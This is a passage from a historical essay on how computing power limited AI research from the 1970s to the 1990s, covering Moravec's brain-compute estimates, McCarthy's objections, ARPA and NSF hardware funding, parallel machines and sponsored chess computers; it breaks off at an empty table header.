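*The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) begins with evidence from animals. Intelligence evolved separately in vertebrates and mollusks, whose last common ancestor resembled a hydra with a primitive net of nerves. In one of Jacques Cousteau's films, an octopus works out how to uncork a fishbowl and eat the lobster inside. Birds and mammals developed similar learning abilities in different parts of the brain. Moravec reasoned that if intelligence evolved several times, it can't be extraordinarily hard to build. By his account, the cleverest animals all have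 about a hundred billion neurons, while seeing images takes a billion and a bee has a million.

Moravec then compared AI to the history of flight. Birds and insects had shown that flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines, such as Samuel Langley with his steam-powered aircraft, found it very difficult. With a strong engine, even a badly shaped airplane can get off the ground, and its builders can improve the wings as they gain experience flying. He thought AI researchers were trying to design the best possible airplane from first principles, which he called honorable but slow.

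The comparison depends on Moravec's claim that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that slow machines made them impractical. A brute-force method tries every possibility, or applies every operation everywhere, instead of relying on a clever shortcut. Moravec thought researchers were spending their careers looking for shortcuts that might not exist. With more computing power, he argued, they could run rival methods against each other and build on whatever worked. They would also get better programming tools, which would speed up further research.

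### How far short the PDP-10 fell

To measure the shortage, Moravec started from a simple image operation, such as subtracting from each point the average of the points around it. A carefully hand-coded program needed at least 10 seconds to do this to a 256 × 256 image on the KA10 model of the PDP-10. Such an image has 65,536 points, a sixteenth of a million, so for a million points:

10 seconds × 16 = 160 seconds per operation

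For human vision, he took the million fibers of the optic nerve as a million-point image. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, so he assumed that it performs a thousand of them on each image. The eye handles about ten images a second:

1,000 operations × 10 images a second = 10,000 operations a second

The PDP-10 took 160 seconds per operation, so it was 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times too slow. Moravec then reduced this gap by "an order of magnitude" because a program can skip uninteresting parts of a picture. That made human vision equal to about 100,000 PDP-10s. He assumed that the programs were written in machine language and that the computer had no other users. He wrote that the same work in interpreted LISP would need 10 to 100 times as many machines.

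The PDP-10 half of this estimate is fairly reliable. Ten seconds at a million instructions a second comes to about 150 instructions per point, close to the 100 he used in his 1990s estimate for the retina. The factor of a thousand for the cortex is much less reliable, because it assumes that the whole visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina.

Moravec also made a second estimate that did not depend on vision. He defined computing power as the logarithm of the number of different states a machine can reach, divided by the time it takes to reach them. In a microsecond, a PDP-10 could execute one of 2^5 instructions using one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations. That is 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits a second. He reduced this to about 10 million because many sequences of instructions have the same result. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each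 either firing or not firing and able to change a thousand times a second:

40 billion bits × 1,000 times a second = 40 trillion bits a second

The ratio is 4 million, which he described as about a million. This method tends to overestimate the brain's computing power, since it assumes every neuron can switch every millisecond regardless of what the others are doing. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, pointed out that the two estimates agree, because the visual cortex makes up about a tenth of the brain. The agreement is reasonably close, but both estimates assume that neurons are wired efficiently, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction.

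Moravec thought money could close the gap within ten years. In 1976, $1,000 bought a small processor and memory that he considered somewhat less powerful than a KA10. A million of these would have cost $1 billion. He expected computing costs to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, which would bring the price to $1 million by 1986. Much of the essay describes how to connect such processors through a network that sorts messages by destination, and how a modified LISP could divide a program among them. He calculated that a network for 1,024 processors would need about four chips per processor and deliver a message in one or two microseconds.

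His price forecast was far too low. It implied that the power of a PDP-10 would cost about $1 in 1986, when AI laboratories were paying tens of thousands of dollars for a 1-MIPS workstation. Some of the gap exists because he priced only processors and memory, without disks or displays. By 1978 he was predicting a human-equivalent machine for $10 million by the start of the next century.

### McCarthy's objections

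McCarthy began his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) by doubting Moravec's conclusions. He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He thought that existing computers, "well enough programmed", could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he accepted that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's millionfold increase.

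These views are consistent, because someone can believe that faster computers are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for AI and still expect them to save a great deal of time. McCarthy and Moravec clearly disagreed about whether the power was necessary, as Moravec called it "an essential ingredient", but they were much closer on whether researchers should want it. Moravec's later accounts leave this out. In 2004 he recalled McCarthy's position as the orthodoxy of the 1970s, which held that existing computers were sufficient and the field needed only some theoretical breakthroughs, or in McCarthy's joke "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

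McCarthy gave no argument for his view that the computers of the time were enough, but he did object to Moravec's reasoning. He called the argument from animals to neural nets fallacious, because evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer could. On this view, a brain's network of neurons is one way to produce intelligence, and a well-designed program might need far less computing power. But McCarthy wasn't sure he had understood this part of the essay, and allowed that Moravec might only have been comparing nerves with hormones.

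He agreed with Moravec's general optimism but called the sentence about known brute-force solutions "simply false". To show why, he used Moravec's own numbers. If human vision applies a thousand operations to an image, then a PDP-10 can do the same to one image in:

1,000 operations × 160 seconds = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours

Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy took the new KL10 to be five times as fast, which gives:

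160,000 seconds ÷ 5 = 32,000 seconds, or about 9 hours

He concluded that the brute-force solution to vision "should be demonstrable". By Moravec's later ratings, the KL10 was less than twice as fast as the KA10, so the run would have taken more than a day, but the slower speed doesn't weaken the argument.

McCarthy was right about vision. A program that interprets a single photograph can run all night, unlike one that steers a robot. If anybody had known how to do vision by brute force, they could have run the program once and shown people the result. But nobody knew which thousand operations to apply or how to get from edges and textures to a description of a room. Moravec's claim was nearer the truth for chess, where a program can search through possible moves.

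A better argument in Moravec's essay is that faster computers would help researchers find the missing methods. If finding the right operations took a thousand trials of nine hours each, the trials would occupy a KL10 with no other users for about a year. On a machine 100,000 times as fast as the KA10, each trial would take 1.6 seconds, and all thousand would take less than half an hour. This is a reason to think that the shortest path to AI includes faster hardware, a possibility McCarthy had conceded.

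Moravec kept his claim despite the objection, repeating the brute-force sentence word for word in the 1978 version of his essay on the PDP-10 and intelligent machines. In *The Endless Frontier*, he acknowledged that a powerful enough computer must also be "properly programmed" and that people disagreed about how long this would take. He added that slow computers were preventing many critical experiments.

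### Knowledge as the bottleneck

Other researchers thought that AI programs needed knowledge more than faster computers. The best-known advocate of this view was Edward Feigenbaum, also at Stanford, whose colleagues built programs that identified chemical compounds and diagnosed infections. These expert systems applied rules that the programmers had collected from specialists. A medical program with a few hundred rules didn't need an enormous computer, but somebody had to interview doctors for months, write down what they knew and correct the rules when they failed. In 1987 Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat called this view the knowledge principle, which holds that a program performs at a high level mainly because of its specific knowledge of its subject. By then Lenat had started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

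McCarthy was waiting for new ideas, possibly from a handful of brilliant people, while Feigenbaum and Lenat thought that much of the remaining work was long and laborious. On either view, a faster processor would not remove the main obstacle.

But large knowledge bases need computing power too. Although Feigenbaum believed that knowledge was the main bottleneck, he also asked for better machines. Writing about the Stanford computer that medical AI projects shared, he reported a "continuing need for more computing capacity" as the community grew and its knowledge-based programs became more complex.

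McCarthy kept to his view in *Basic Questions*, a later set of questions and answers about AI. He noted that some people believed AI required much faster computers as well as new ideas. He thought the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. In a recorded talk, *AI will be simple*, he explained why he expected the answer to look easy in hindsight. If AI took 200 years, he said, the hardest part of the textbook to write would be explaining why nobody had thought of it 200 years before. He thought that AI is about things "on the surface of our minds", which people are bad at observing. For example, Leibniz invented binary numbers, but nobody came up with propositional logic until Boole did 150 years later.

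Moravec rejected this assumption. In his 1998 reply to the economist Hanson, he wrote that McCarthy, Newell and Simon had made "a giant mistake" in thinking they could achieve full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. So by 1998 he accepted that AI needed knowledge as well as speed. The remaining dispute was over how much computing happens below the level people can observe in themselves. McCarthy's view implied that a logician could write down most of thought and a slow computer could run it, while Moravec's implied that introspection misses most of the computing and that vision is a better guide than logic to how much is needed.

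### What the laboratories asked for

If leading researchers believed their computers were fast enough, they might have asked for less hardware and so helped cause the freeze. Moravec changed his mind about how much such attitudes mattered. In 1976 he blamed wishful thinking, a feeling that nothing could be done, and a fear that admitting the shortage would make AI look impractical and reduce its funding. He also blamed "scientific snobbery", the hope that AI would turn out like theoretical physics, with a few laws to discover and easy engineering afterwards. In 1978 he wrote that these attitudes had kept AI on computers "less powerful than absolutely necessary". By 1998 he considered McCarthy's disbelief that AI needed faster computers a minor cause, though McCarthy had passed it on to generations of students. He thought the major cause was that AI never had enough money for a supercomputer.

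The laboratories' letters to ARPA are one way to test this, and they mostly show researchers asking for more speed. In August 1970 McCarthy wrote to Lawrence Roberts at ARPA about Super Foonly, a computer meant to be ten times as fast as the PDP-10. He described a "computer capacity crisis" that was especially acute at Stanford, where the main picture-processing programs were just coming into use (Stanford University, 1970). He put the cost of parts at slightly under $100,000 and said the laboratory could pay for them from its existing equipment budget if necessary. He also answered five objections he expected, such as that universities should not build computers and that industry would produce a fast enough one, but none of the five was that AI didn't need the speed.

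McCarthy mentioned in a postscript that about two years earlier he had suppressed a proposal from the engineer Dave Poole to build a computer. This is the clearest case of a laboratory head turning down more computing power. But he did not say he thought the power unnecessary, and the laboratory was getting its new PDP-10 at about that time. He wrote that "this time" he was confident the new proposal was the best way to meet the laboratory's needs, so he may have doubted the first plan.

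Carnegie Mellon's researchers wanted much more. In *C.ai*, Bell, Freeman and colleagues (1971) proposed a shared computer for all of ARPA's AI groups with at least 100 times the power of a PDP-10. It would have combined ten of Stanford's planned processors with about 60 times the memory of a full-sized PDP-10. The fifteen authors included Newell, whom Moravec later accused of underestimating how much computing intelligence requires. They presented a draft to ARPA and the main AI laboratories in April 1971. The first reason they listed for the PDP-10's popularity was that it was the only computer a group could afford. They also noted an obstacle to sharing one large machine, that "everyone would like to have his own".

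Stanford's letters also show that money was not always the problem. In June 1972, Les Earnest, the laboratory's executive officer, asked in a letter titled *Central Processor Procurement* to trade in its KA10 processor and pay $150,000 for a KI10, which would be twice as fast. He wrote that more than 100 full-time programmers were sharing the one PDP-10 and that projects that made heavy demands on it often suffered. The existing ARPA contract had enough money for the purchase.

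The following month the laboratory received funds for Super Foonly instead, and in December it received formal permission to build it. *Design Review of a High Speed Special Processing Unit* (1973) lists a budget of about $578,000 for the whole project, of which $267,000 was still to be spent. McCarthy was scheduled to present the goals at the review in January. ARPA then asked the laboratory not to build the machine.

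Earnest (1973), *Decommitment of the Processor Project*, is a letter to the program manager, Stephen Crocker, about the decision to stop the project. Earnest wrote it at two in the morning, while 22 people were running jobs on the computer. The reviewers had apparently accepted the design and expected a working processor by the end of the year. Crocker said the project was stopped because the schedule had slipped and the technical environment was changing. Earnest admitted that the designers' estimates had been optimistic, and he had heard that DEC was planning a machine that might come within a factor of two of theirs. But he argued that the new processor, four times as fast as a KI10, was still worth about $350,000 including debugging. When he suggested spending the money on a KI10 instead, Crocker said this was not possible. The laboratory gave up $200,000 that ARPA had already allocated.

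Two weeks later, the laboratory offered a manufacturer the design rights in exchange for about $195,000 worth of components, explaining that ARPA had paid for the design but would not pay for the hardware (Stanford University, 1973). These letters show that ARPA had decided by February 1973 not to fund construction, although later accounts date the end of its support to 1974.

In this case McCarthy wanted the faster machine and ARPA had set the money aside, so neither of Moravec's explanations from 1998 fits well. ARPA's program manager preferred not to pay for an unusual computer when the industry seemed likely to produce something similar. That was a reasonable judgment about the market, but it hurt Stanford, which did not get a KL10 until the late 1970s. Super Foonly would have given one leading laboratory nearly 10 MIPS by about the end of 1973, well above the plateau in Moravec's chart,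 although dozens of users would have had to share it.

Lack of money better explains why AI had no supercomputer. But Moravec exaggerated in 1998 when he wrote that pooling the "few millions" spent on AI over decades would not have bought one. The budget of ARPA's speech program alone would have been enough.

McCarthy's own research was also limited by hardware. In December 1974 he asked ARPA for $130,000 to double the computer's memory, some of which dated from 1966. According to the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Proposal for Supplementary Capital Equipment Funding* (1974), programs for formal logic often took up more than 80,000 words of memory, and as many as five people ran them at once. Five such programs needed more than 400,000 words, but the machine had 262,144. It had to keep swapping programs to disk and back, which "effectively halts progress in some areas". McCarthy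 also expected to need a KL10 or something like it. This was consistent with his belief, 17 months later, that a PDP-10 with the right program could be intelligent, because a hundred people trying to find that program needed much more than one PDP-10 between them.

Stanford offered to use its own equipment budget for Super Foonly even though it needed other hardware, which suggests that the demand was real. Grant proposals alone would be weaker evidence, because laboratories have an incentive to exaggerate their needs.

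Researchers' beliefs about what limited progress in AI may still have reduced how much computing power the laboratories asked for. Stanford requested machines two to ten times as fast as the one it had, and Carnegie Mellon a hundred times as fast, while Moravec thought that human-level AI needed machines a million times as fast. Researchers who expected progress to come from theory had little reason to campaign for the kind of national project he wanted. These beliefs may also have affected which problems people worked on. According to Hanson, many AI researchers avoided chess, speech and vision because they thought computing power limited progress there, and chose subjects where they thought knowledge was the limit. A student who switched from vision to expert systems for that reason would have reduced the demand for faster computers.

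## The 1980s: more groups, cheaper machines and costly parallel computers

AI funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, and laboratories finally replaced their PDP-10s. But Moravec recalls that the number of research groups had also grown, so each had only a modest amount to spend on computers. Many bought DEC's VAX, which cost about $100,000 and ran at 1 MIPS, hardly faster than the PDP-10. By the middle of the decade, individual researchers were getting their own workstations. A typical one, the Sun-3, cost about $10,000, and Moravec also rates it at 1 MIPS.

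The main change was that fewer people shared each computer. Smaller computers for single projects replaced departmental ones, and workstations for individuals followed. Researchers no longer had to wait for one another, but a program that had run alone on a VAX at night ran no faster on a Sun-3.

### Lisp machines

Some laboratories first bought Lisp machines, single-user computers with processors designed for LISP. On an ordinary computer, many of a LISP program's instructions check what kind of data it is handling. A Lisp machine made these checks in hardware while it did the calculation. The design came from MIT's AI laboratory, and many of its programmers left to join two competing companies, Symbolics and LISP Machines Inc. (LMI). Xerox and Texas Instruments also sold Lisp machines. A MIPS rating is a poor guide to their speed, because one of their instructions could replace several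 on a VAX. They ran LISP programs somewhat faster than a VAX, but not tens of times faster.

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) records in detail what these machines cost. It is a history of the DARPA program of the same name, which began in 1983 and bought computers in bulk for the researchers it funded. In March 1984 DARPA authorized the purchase of 30 Symbolics 3600s for $2,759,325, or about $92,000 each after a discount of roughly 35%. Symbolics had little competition then. The purchasing agent, the Information Sciences Institute, had tested an LMI prototype that ran at half its proper clock speed with a broken cache memory. Xerox declined to provide a machine for testing, and Texas Instruments was far from production. In a second round, DARPA bought 20 more Symbolics machines for $54,600 each.

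In March 1985 ISI told researchers that they could choose any commercial equipment that suited their projects. By early 1986 they were mostly choosing ordinary workstations. DARPA's program bought 23 Suns that February, and by June it had 45 on order. The new workstations ran Lisp well enough, and Lisp machines cost three to four times as much even after DARPA's discounts. Lisp machine makers sold too few to bring the price down, while workstation companies could use commercial chips, which were improving rapidly. Symbolics sold the program 83 Lisp machines, Texas Instruments 10, Xerox 5 and LMI one. LMI went out of business in 1987, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993, years after Xerox and Texas Instruments had abandoned the market.

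Roland and Shiman conclude that AI researchers were out of touch with the wider hardware industry and that DARPA "followed them blindly down a dead end". Ronald Ohlander, who managed the purchases, protested that DARPA had simply bought what people asked for. On either account, the researchers chose the machines. They first picked the most convenient to program and then the cheapest, and both times they wanted a computer for each person.

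### More people and more equipment

Moravec's explanation for the freeze holds only if the number of researchers and machines grew about as fast as the money. The National Research Council's history has figures for computer science as a whole, which included AI.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Departments granting doctorates, US and Canada | 56 (1975) | 148 (1995) |
| New doctorates with a known first job | 242 (1975) | 857 (1990) |
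| Federal funding for university research | $65 million (1976) | $360 million (1994) |
| University spending on research equipment, after inflation | $25 million (1981) | $75 million (1995) |

American universities awarded over 900 doctorates in computer science in 1995. The number had leveled off between 1976 and 1982, so it was probably around 250 in 1981. On that estimate, it grew a little under fourfold from 1981 to 1995, while spending on research equipment tripled, so equipment spending per new researcher stayed level or fell slightly.

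This supports Moravec's account, since the extra money did go to more people. But if the money per person was roughly constant while computing became a hundred times cheaper, the computing power available to each person must have grown greatly. Most of that gain came from people no longer having to share machines, so it does not appear in Moravec's chart.

The average computer science department could not afford anything close to a supercomputer. In 1988 departments spent $45 million on equipment. If the number of departments granting doctorates rose steadily, there were about 115 by then, so each spent nearly $400,000 on average, enough for four VAXes or about 40 Sun-3s. The departments spent another $32 million that year on maintenance, technicians and other running costs.

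A large grant could be split among several researchers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Brown University $2,736,377 for 1982 to 1987, according to the university's *An Integrated Experimental Environment for Research in Computer Science*. The page lists nine investigators, which works out to about $61,000 each per year. One was Eugene Charniak, an AI researcher who worked on language, but most of the others did not work on AI.

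DARPA had long favored a few institutions, but from the mid-1980s it had to award even basic research contracts competitively. According to the National Academies, this spread DARPA's support somewhat more widely.

### The Feldman and Lax reports

Two reports to the government dealt with the shortage of computers at universities. The first, *Rejuvenating experimental computer science*, grew out of an NSF workshop in November 1978 and appeared the following year. It is usually called the Feldman report, after one of its editors, though Bell, Galler and colleagues wrote the text. Gordon Bell had helped to propose a giant shared computer for AI in 1971 and was now at DEC, which made the VAX. Before the workshop, the organizers asked every American computer science department that granted doctorates to describe its problems. The report's main concern was that departments could no longer afford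 the equipment for experimental research. The professional society that published it added its own paper on the "crisis" in the field.

The government responded fairly quickly. NSF already spent between $1 million and $2 million a year on a program for computing equipment. In 1981 it added the Coordinated Experimental Research program, partly because it feared that poorly equipped departments were producing too few doctorates. Spending on the new program rose from $5.7 million in 1981 to $15 million in 1985, which was 39% of the budget of NSF's computer research division. Companies also gave selected departments modest cash grants and equipment discounts, according to *What is experimental computer science*, a later article on the debate.

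But this money mostly bought more machines of the usual kind. According to the University of Washington's *Eden Node Machine, 1982*, the program's first award went to the university for a "building-sized computer". It was a network of VAX-11/750s, which were smaller and slower than the VAX-11/780. The researchers wanted to study ways for many computers to work together, but this did not make individual AI programs run faster.

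The second report, *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982), described how universities had lost access to the fastest computers. NSF ended its program for university computing facilities in 1972, and at about the same time IBM stopped giving universities generous discounts. No American campus installed the CDC 7600, the most advanced scientific computer of the early 1970s, although researchers at several foreign universities could use one. By 1982 only two American universities had a supercomputer.

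Lax's panel blamed how the government funded research. A supercomputer served many groups, but most grants went to individual researchers, who had to weigh the cost of computing against staff salaries. Fields such as fusion and atmospheric science did better because their agencies paid for national computing centers directly. AI had no such center for large computations. The panel's examples of urgent needs, such as designing aircraft wings and simulating nuclear reactors, came from physics and engineering.

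In 1985 NSF began paying for supercomputer centers. It first chose Princeton, Cornell, the University of California at San Diego and the University of Illinois, with a $200 million grant and a network linking them to about 30 other schools, as Time's *Matriculating at Supercomputer U* reported. A fifth center followed. The Illinois center went to Larry Smarr, who had written a paper on the "supercomputer famine" for Lax's panel and had once resorted to an American-made Cray in West Germany. By 1996 the centers' budget had reached $71 million, almost as much as all universities spent on computer science research equipment in 1995.

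Few AI researchers seem to have used the supercomputer centers. According to the National Research Council, some computer scientists complained that the centers were of little value to their field and mainly served other disciplines. Roland and Shiman write that supercomputers of this kind "were of little use to AI researchers" because the machines were designed for arithmetic on long lists of numbers. A typical LISP program instead follows chains of addresses from one item to the next, so such a machine can do little to speed it up.

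This explanation fits expert systems but not vision. The first stages of a vision program apply the same arithmetic to every point of an image, which a Cray did well. Vision researchers faced more practical obstacles. They had to rewrite their programs for an unfamiliar machine and apply for time on it, and a robot that needs an answer within a second cannot wait in a queue at a distant center. Even some physicists and engineers found access awkward. Before the centers opened, three university supercomputers and a few others stood idle much of the time, which AIP attributed partly to unfamiliarity and partly to how their owners charged for them. The main exception in AI was computer chess, which did use supercomputers.

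### Strategic Computing

DARPA's Strategic Computing program was the main attempt to get AI out of the freeze by spending more money. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), budgeted $50 million for the first year, $95 million for the second and $150 million for the third, and estimated a five-year total of $600 million. That was 40 times the budget of the five-year speech program of the 1970s, though the money also had to cover chip manufacturing, computer design and military applications. By the time it ended in 1993, Strategic Computing had become a billion-dollar program, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology.

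The planners agreed with Moravec that AI needed far faster machines. One of their goals was a military vehicle that could drive itself at up to 60 kilometers an hour. Scaling up from laboratory experiments, they estimated that its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second. The most powerful conventional computers ran at 30 to 40 million, which was too slow by a factor of between 250 and about 3,000. The vehicle's computers also had to weigh less than 500 pounds and run on less than a kilowatt.

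Their figures for expert systems offer an independent check on the freeze. An expert system works by applying, or "firing", one rule after another. DARPA put the rate at the time at 50 to 100 rules per second and wrote that a single firing could take tens of thousands of instructions. With 10,000 instructions per rule:

50 to 100 rules a second × 10,000 instructions = 0.5 to 1 million instructions per second

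At 30,000 instructions per rule, the expert systems of 1983 ran at 1.5 to 3 MIPS. Either estimate is about the speed that Moravec claimed. The vehicle's navigation system would have to fire 7,000 rules a second, which needs at least 70 MIPS.

Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office, thought that intelligent software would need a thousandfold increase in computing power to run in real time. He did not expect it to come from conventional supercomputers. Their designers were already struggling to remove the heat from their circuits and to shorten the wires between them. So DARPA paid for parallel computers, in which many processors work on a problem at once. These were some of the main ones that Roland and Shiman describe:

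| Machine | Builder | Design | Main AI use intended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Butterfly | Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) | Up to 128 ordinary microprocessors that share all the memory | Expert systems |
| Connection Machine | MIT, then Thinking Machines | Thousands of very simple processors, each with its own small memory | Searching networks of facts, processing images |
| Warp | Carnegie Mellon | A line of processors that pass data along like an assembly line | Vision and other signal processing |
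| DADO | Columbia | 1,023 processors connected like the branches of a tree | Rule-based expert systems |

Danny Hillis proposed the Connection Machine in 1981 as a graduate student in MIT's AI laboratory. In an ordinary computer, data moves between the memory and a single processor a piece at a time. Hillis wanted to build a computer from many cells, each a small processor with its own small block of memory. A program could then store each fact in its own cell and send one instruction to all the cells at once, instead of examining the facts in turn. With an image, each cell would hold one point, and all the cells could average their points with neighboring points at the same time. Hillis planned a prototype with about 128,000 processors, then a machine with a million. In 1983 he helped found Thinking Machines to build and sell the Connection Machine.

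The Butterfly was closest to being ready. DARPA had funded it since 1977 and considered it the only fairly mature machine that could run the expert systems for its military applications. BBN had a version with ten processors in 1983 and installed the first one with 128 in February 1985. By March 1986 there were 19 Butterflies at research and application sites, including the University of Rochester and the University of California, Berkeley. Only two had 128 processors, and DARPA had ordered ten machines with 16 each. Each processor was a Motorola 68000, also used in the first Macintosh, which Moravec rated at half a MIPS. At that rate, 16 processors provide 8 MIPS and 128 provide 64, if the programmer can keep them all busy. The larger Butterflies were well above the plateau in Moravec's chart, but few AI programs could have used all their processors at once without a major redesign.

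The Connection Machine reached only a few AI laboratories. Several, including SRI, received the second model, the CM-2, with 4,096 processors. Moravec wrote that these machines "got very little use". Gwern's *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that the program had mixed results because it was too early for many of its goals. This seems right for the parallel machines, since DARPA could pay for more processors but researchers still had to work out how to program them.

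### Moravec's test of the Connection Machine

Moravec spent a sabbatical year at Thinking Machines in 1992 and tried to run his own robot program on a CM-2. In his 1998 reply to Hanson, he reported that the program never ran at more than about 40 MIPS with 4,096 processors. The Sun Sparc-2 workstation on his desk ran at 20 MIPS. He concluded that it would have been "far better, cheaper and more convenient" to use two Sparc-2s.

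The program built a map of a robot's surroundings. *Robot Spatial Perception by Stereoscopic Vision and 3D Evidence Grids* (Moravec, 1996) explains the method. The map is a grid of cells, each recording the evidence that something occupies that space. When a sensor detects an object two meters away, the program adds evidence that the space at two meters is full and that the space between the object and the sensor is empty. The evidence from each reading forms a second, smaller grid, which the program has to rotate and shift to match the sensor's position before adding it to the map.

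This was hard for the CM-2 because its processors sat in a fixed grid with slow connections. When the pattern and the map lined up, each processor already had the two numbers it needed to add. After a rotation, one of the numbers could be on a distant processor, and the machine had to move it before adding them. Each new reading required a new alignment, so the processors spent most of their time waiting for data. Moravec tried about half a dozen ways of arranging the program but could not avoid these delays. The whole machine ran at 40 MIPS, which is only about 10,000 useful instructions per second for each processor.

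He wrote that other users had the same experience, but the test covers only one program, which was fairly unsuited to the machine. A program that smoothed a single image would have needed far less communication. Thinking Machines' next model, the CM-5, connected ordinary Sparc processors through a more flexible network. Moravec thought it would have been more useful to AI, but the smallest version cost a few million dollars, and he knew of no AI project that could afford one.

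In the end, he did not need a supercomputer for his maps. His flat maps of the 1980s had taken 1 to 10 MIPS, and he expected three-dimensional ones to need a thousand times as much. He had gone to Thinking Machines intending to use a CM-5. Instead, seven months of intense programming produced a version about 100 times as fast as he had expected. His account of the savings roughly explains that number:

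- Most sensor patterns are symmetrical around the direction in which the sensor points, so the program can store a flat pattern and sweep it around that line. This and related shortcuts made it at least 10 times as fast as simply rotating one three-dimensional grid inside another.
- Updating only the cone of space that the sensor can see, and not the whole box around it, saved a factor of 4.
- A better compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, gave another factor of 2.5.

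These factors multiply to 10 × 4 × 2.5 = 100. On the Sparc-2, which he rated at 25 MIPS in this paper, the new program could add 4,000 narrow beams of evidence per second to a map of about two million cells.

So better programming sped up Moravec's work by a factor of 100, while the parallel machine sped it up by a factor of 2. This fits poorly with his view that computing power set the pace of AI. But the efficient program still needed a workstation 20 times as fast as the computers of the freeze. At 1 MIPS it would have processed only about 160 beams per second, and a single pair of camera images later produced about 5,000.

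### The five-year delay

Moravec thought the CM-2 was an example of a general problem. Robotics groups had tried for decades to build cheap special-purpose computers for vision. By his account, the hardware and compilers always took about five years to work well enough to use, and by then general-purpose computers offered the same power for less.

By his own figures, computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months in the 1980s, so it grew about tenfold in five years. A special machine that began with ten times the computing power per dollar of a workstation would therefore have lost its whole advantage by the time it worked. It had to start much further ahead to be worth the trouble of learning to program.

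An earlier ARPA project was delayed even longer. In 1966 the agency began funding ILLIAC IV, a parallel computer that was supposed to perform a billion operations per second with 256 processors. The builders completed only a quarter of it, in 1972, and did not have it fully working until 1975. According to Roland and Shiman, it ran at about a twentieth of the planned speed and cost $31 million instead of $8 million, and software then doubled the total. But its design was so far ahead of other computers that, despite the delay, it was the fastest in the world from 1975 for some problems, such as simulating the flow of fluids. AI laboratories never had the money for a machine that far ahead.

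Stephen Squires, who managed DARPA's parallel computers in the 1980s, concluded that ILLIAC IV had tried too many new technologies at once. He preferred to change one thing at a time, and some machines in his program used commercial parts. The Butterfly, which used standard microprocessors, grew from 10 processors to 128 in about 16 months. Warp became much more capable when its designers could buy a fast arithmetic chip from Weitek.

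Warp is also one of the best examples of a parallel machine that helped AI. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon used it to train neural networks, including ALVINN, which learned to steer a van. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying and adding long lists of numbers in a fixed order, so data can flow steadily from one processor to the next and the processors rarely have to wait. Speech recognition benefited in a similar way. In 1992 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated its Sphinx II program on a 15-MIPS workstation with special signal-processing circuits that added another 100 MIPS. General-purpose computers that fast were not yet common in laboratories.

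Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who joined the 1998 exchange between Moravec and Hanson, agreed that special hardware had usually been more trouble than it was worth. But he thought reprogrammable chips, whose circuits a user can rearrange for each task, might be different because manufacturers already sold them in large numbers for other purposes, so they would improve about as fast as ordinary processors. Moravec accepted that special hardware sometimes helped, as with graphics circuits and the signal processors in modems, but said the advantage might not last. Motorola was leaving the hardware modem business because ordinary computers could now do the work in software. Clemmensen replied that hardware engineers then move on to harder tasks, such as the faster ADSL modems, which still needed special chips.

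## Computer chess, the field that kept getting faster machines

Chess programmers worked in the same decades as other AI researchers, and often at the same universities, but computer companies repeatedly gave them much faster machines. Chess is therefore the closest thing to a comparison group for the freeze. In 1978 the leading chess program ran on a Control Data Cyber 176, which executed about 18 million instructions per second, while many AI researchers were still sharing PDP-10s that executed just under 1 million. By 1997 a chess machine had beaten the world champion. Moravec saw this as an early sign of what faster computers could do for the rest of AI.

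### Why companies lent their computers

Moravec counted IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel among the sponsors of computer chess since 1960. He attributed their generosity to the "millions of dollars of free advertising" that a winning machine brought in.

Documents from the time support him. According to ChessBase, publicity was one of the goals of the first big computer chess tournament, held in New York in 1970. For the 1975 tournament, the minicomputer maker Data General supplied one of the organizers with a Nova 2. The organizer recalled in Creative Computing (1977) that it was the only competing computer in the room; the others played by telephone.

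Control Data did the most in the 1970s, supporting a program called Chess that Larry Atkin and David Slate had developed at Northwestern University. David Cahlander, a Control Data engineer who had helped develop the Cyber 176, joined their team. In 1977 he arranged for the program to use a Cyber 176 at the company's headquarters for a game against the Scottish master David Levy. Levy had a bet with McCarthy, who had predicted in 1968 that a computer would beat Levy within ten years. The press release from Carnegie Mellon University (1977), which hosted the game, mentioned "Control Data's giant CYBER-176 supercomputer". That August, Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977) reported on the world computer championship and named the company and the model. A caption in the program for the 1980 championship, published by Ars Electronica (1980), calls the Cyber 176 the computer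 of the world chess champion.

Lending a computer for chess also took up little machine time, because the program needed it mainly during games, while a robotics laboratory would have needed it every day for years. Frey's *CHESS 4.5* lists the computing time for each move of a game that the program won in February 1977 against Charles Fenner, an expert rated 2016. The times add up to about 51 minutes.

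Spending on chess hardware fell once the publicity had peaked. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimated what the computers behind chess programs cost. The cost peaked in 1996 and 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, and then declined. (This is Neil Thompson of MIT, not Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who built the chess machine Belle.)

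### The main machines

Chess federations rate players on a scale where a 200-point lead means the stronger player should score about 76%. In the United States, class C players are rated from 1400 to 1599 and masters start at 2200. Most grandmasters are above 2500.

| Program | Year | Hardware | Positions per second | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
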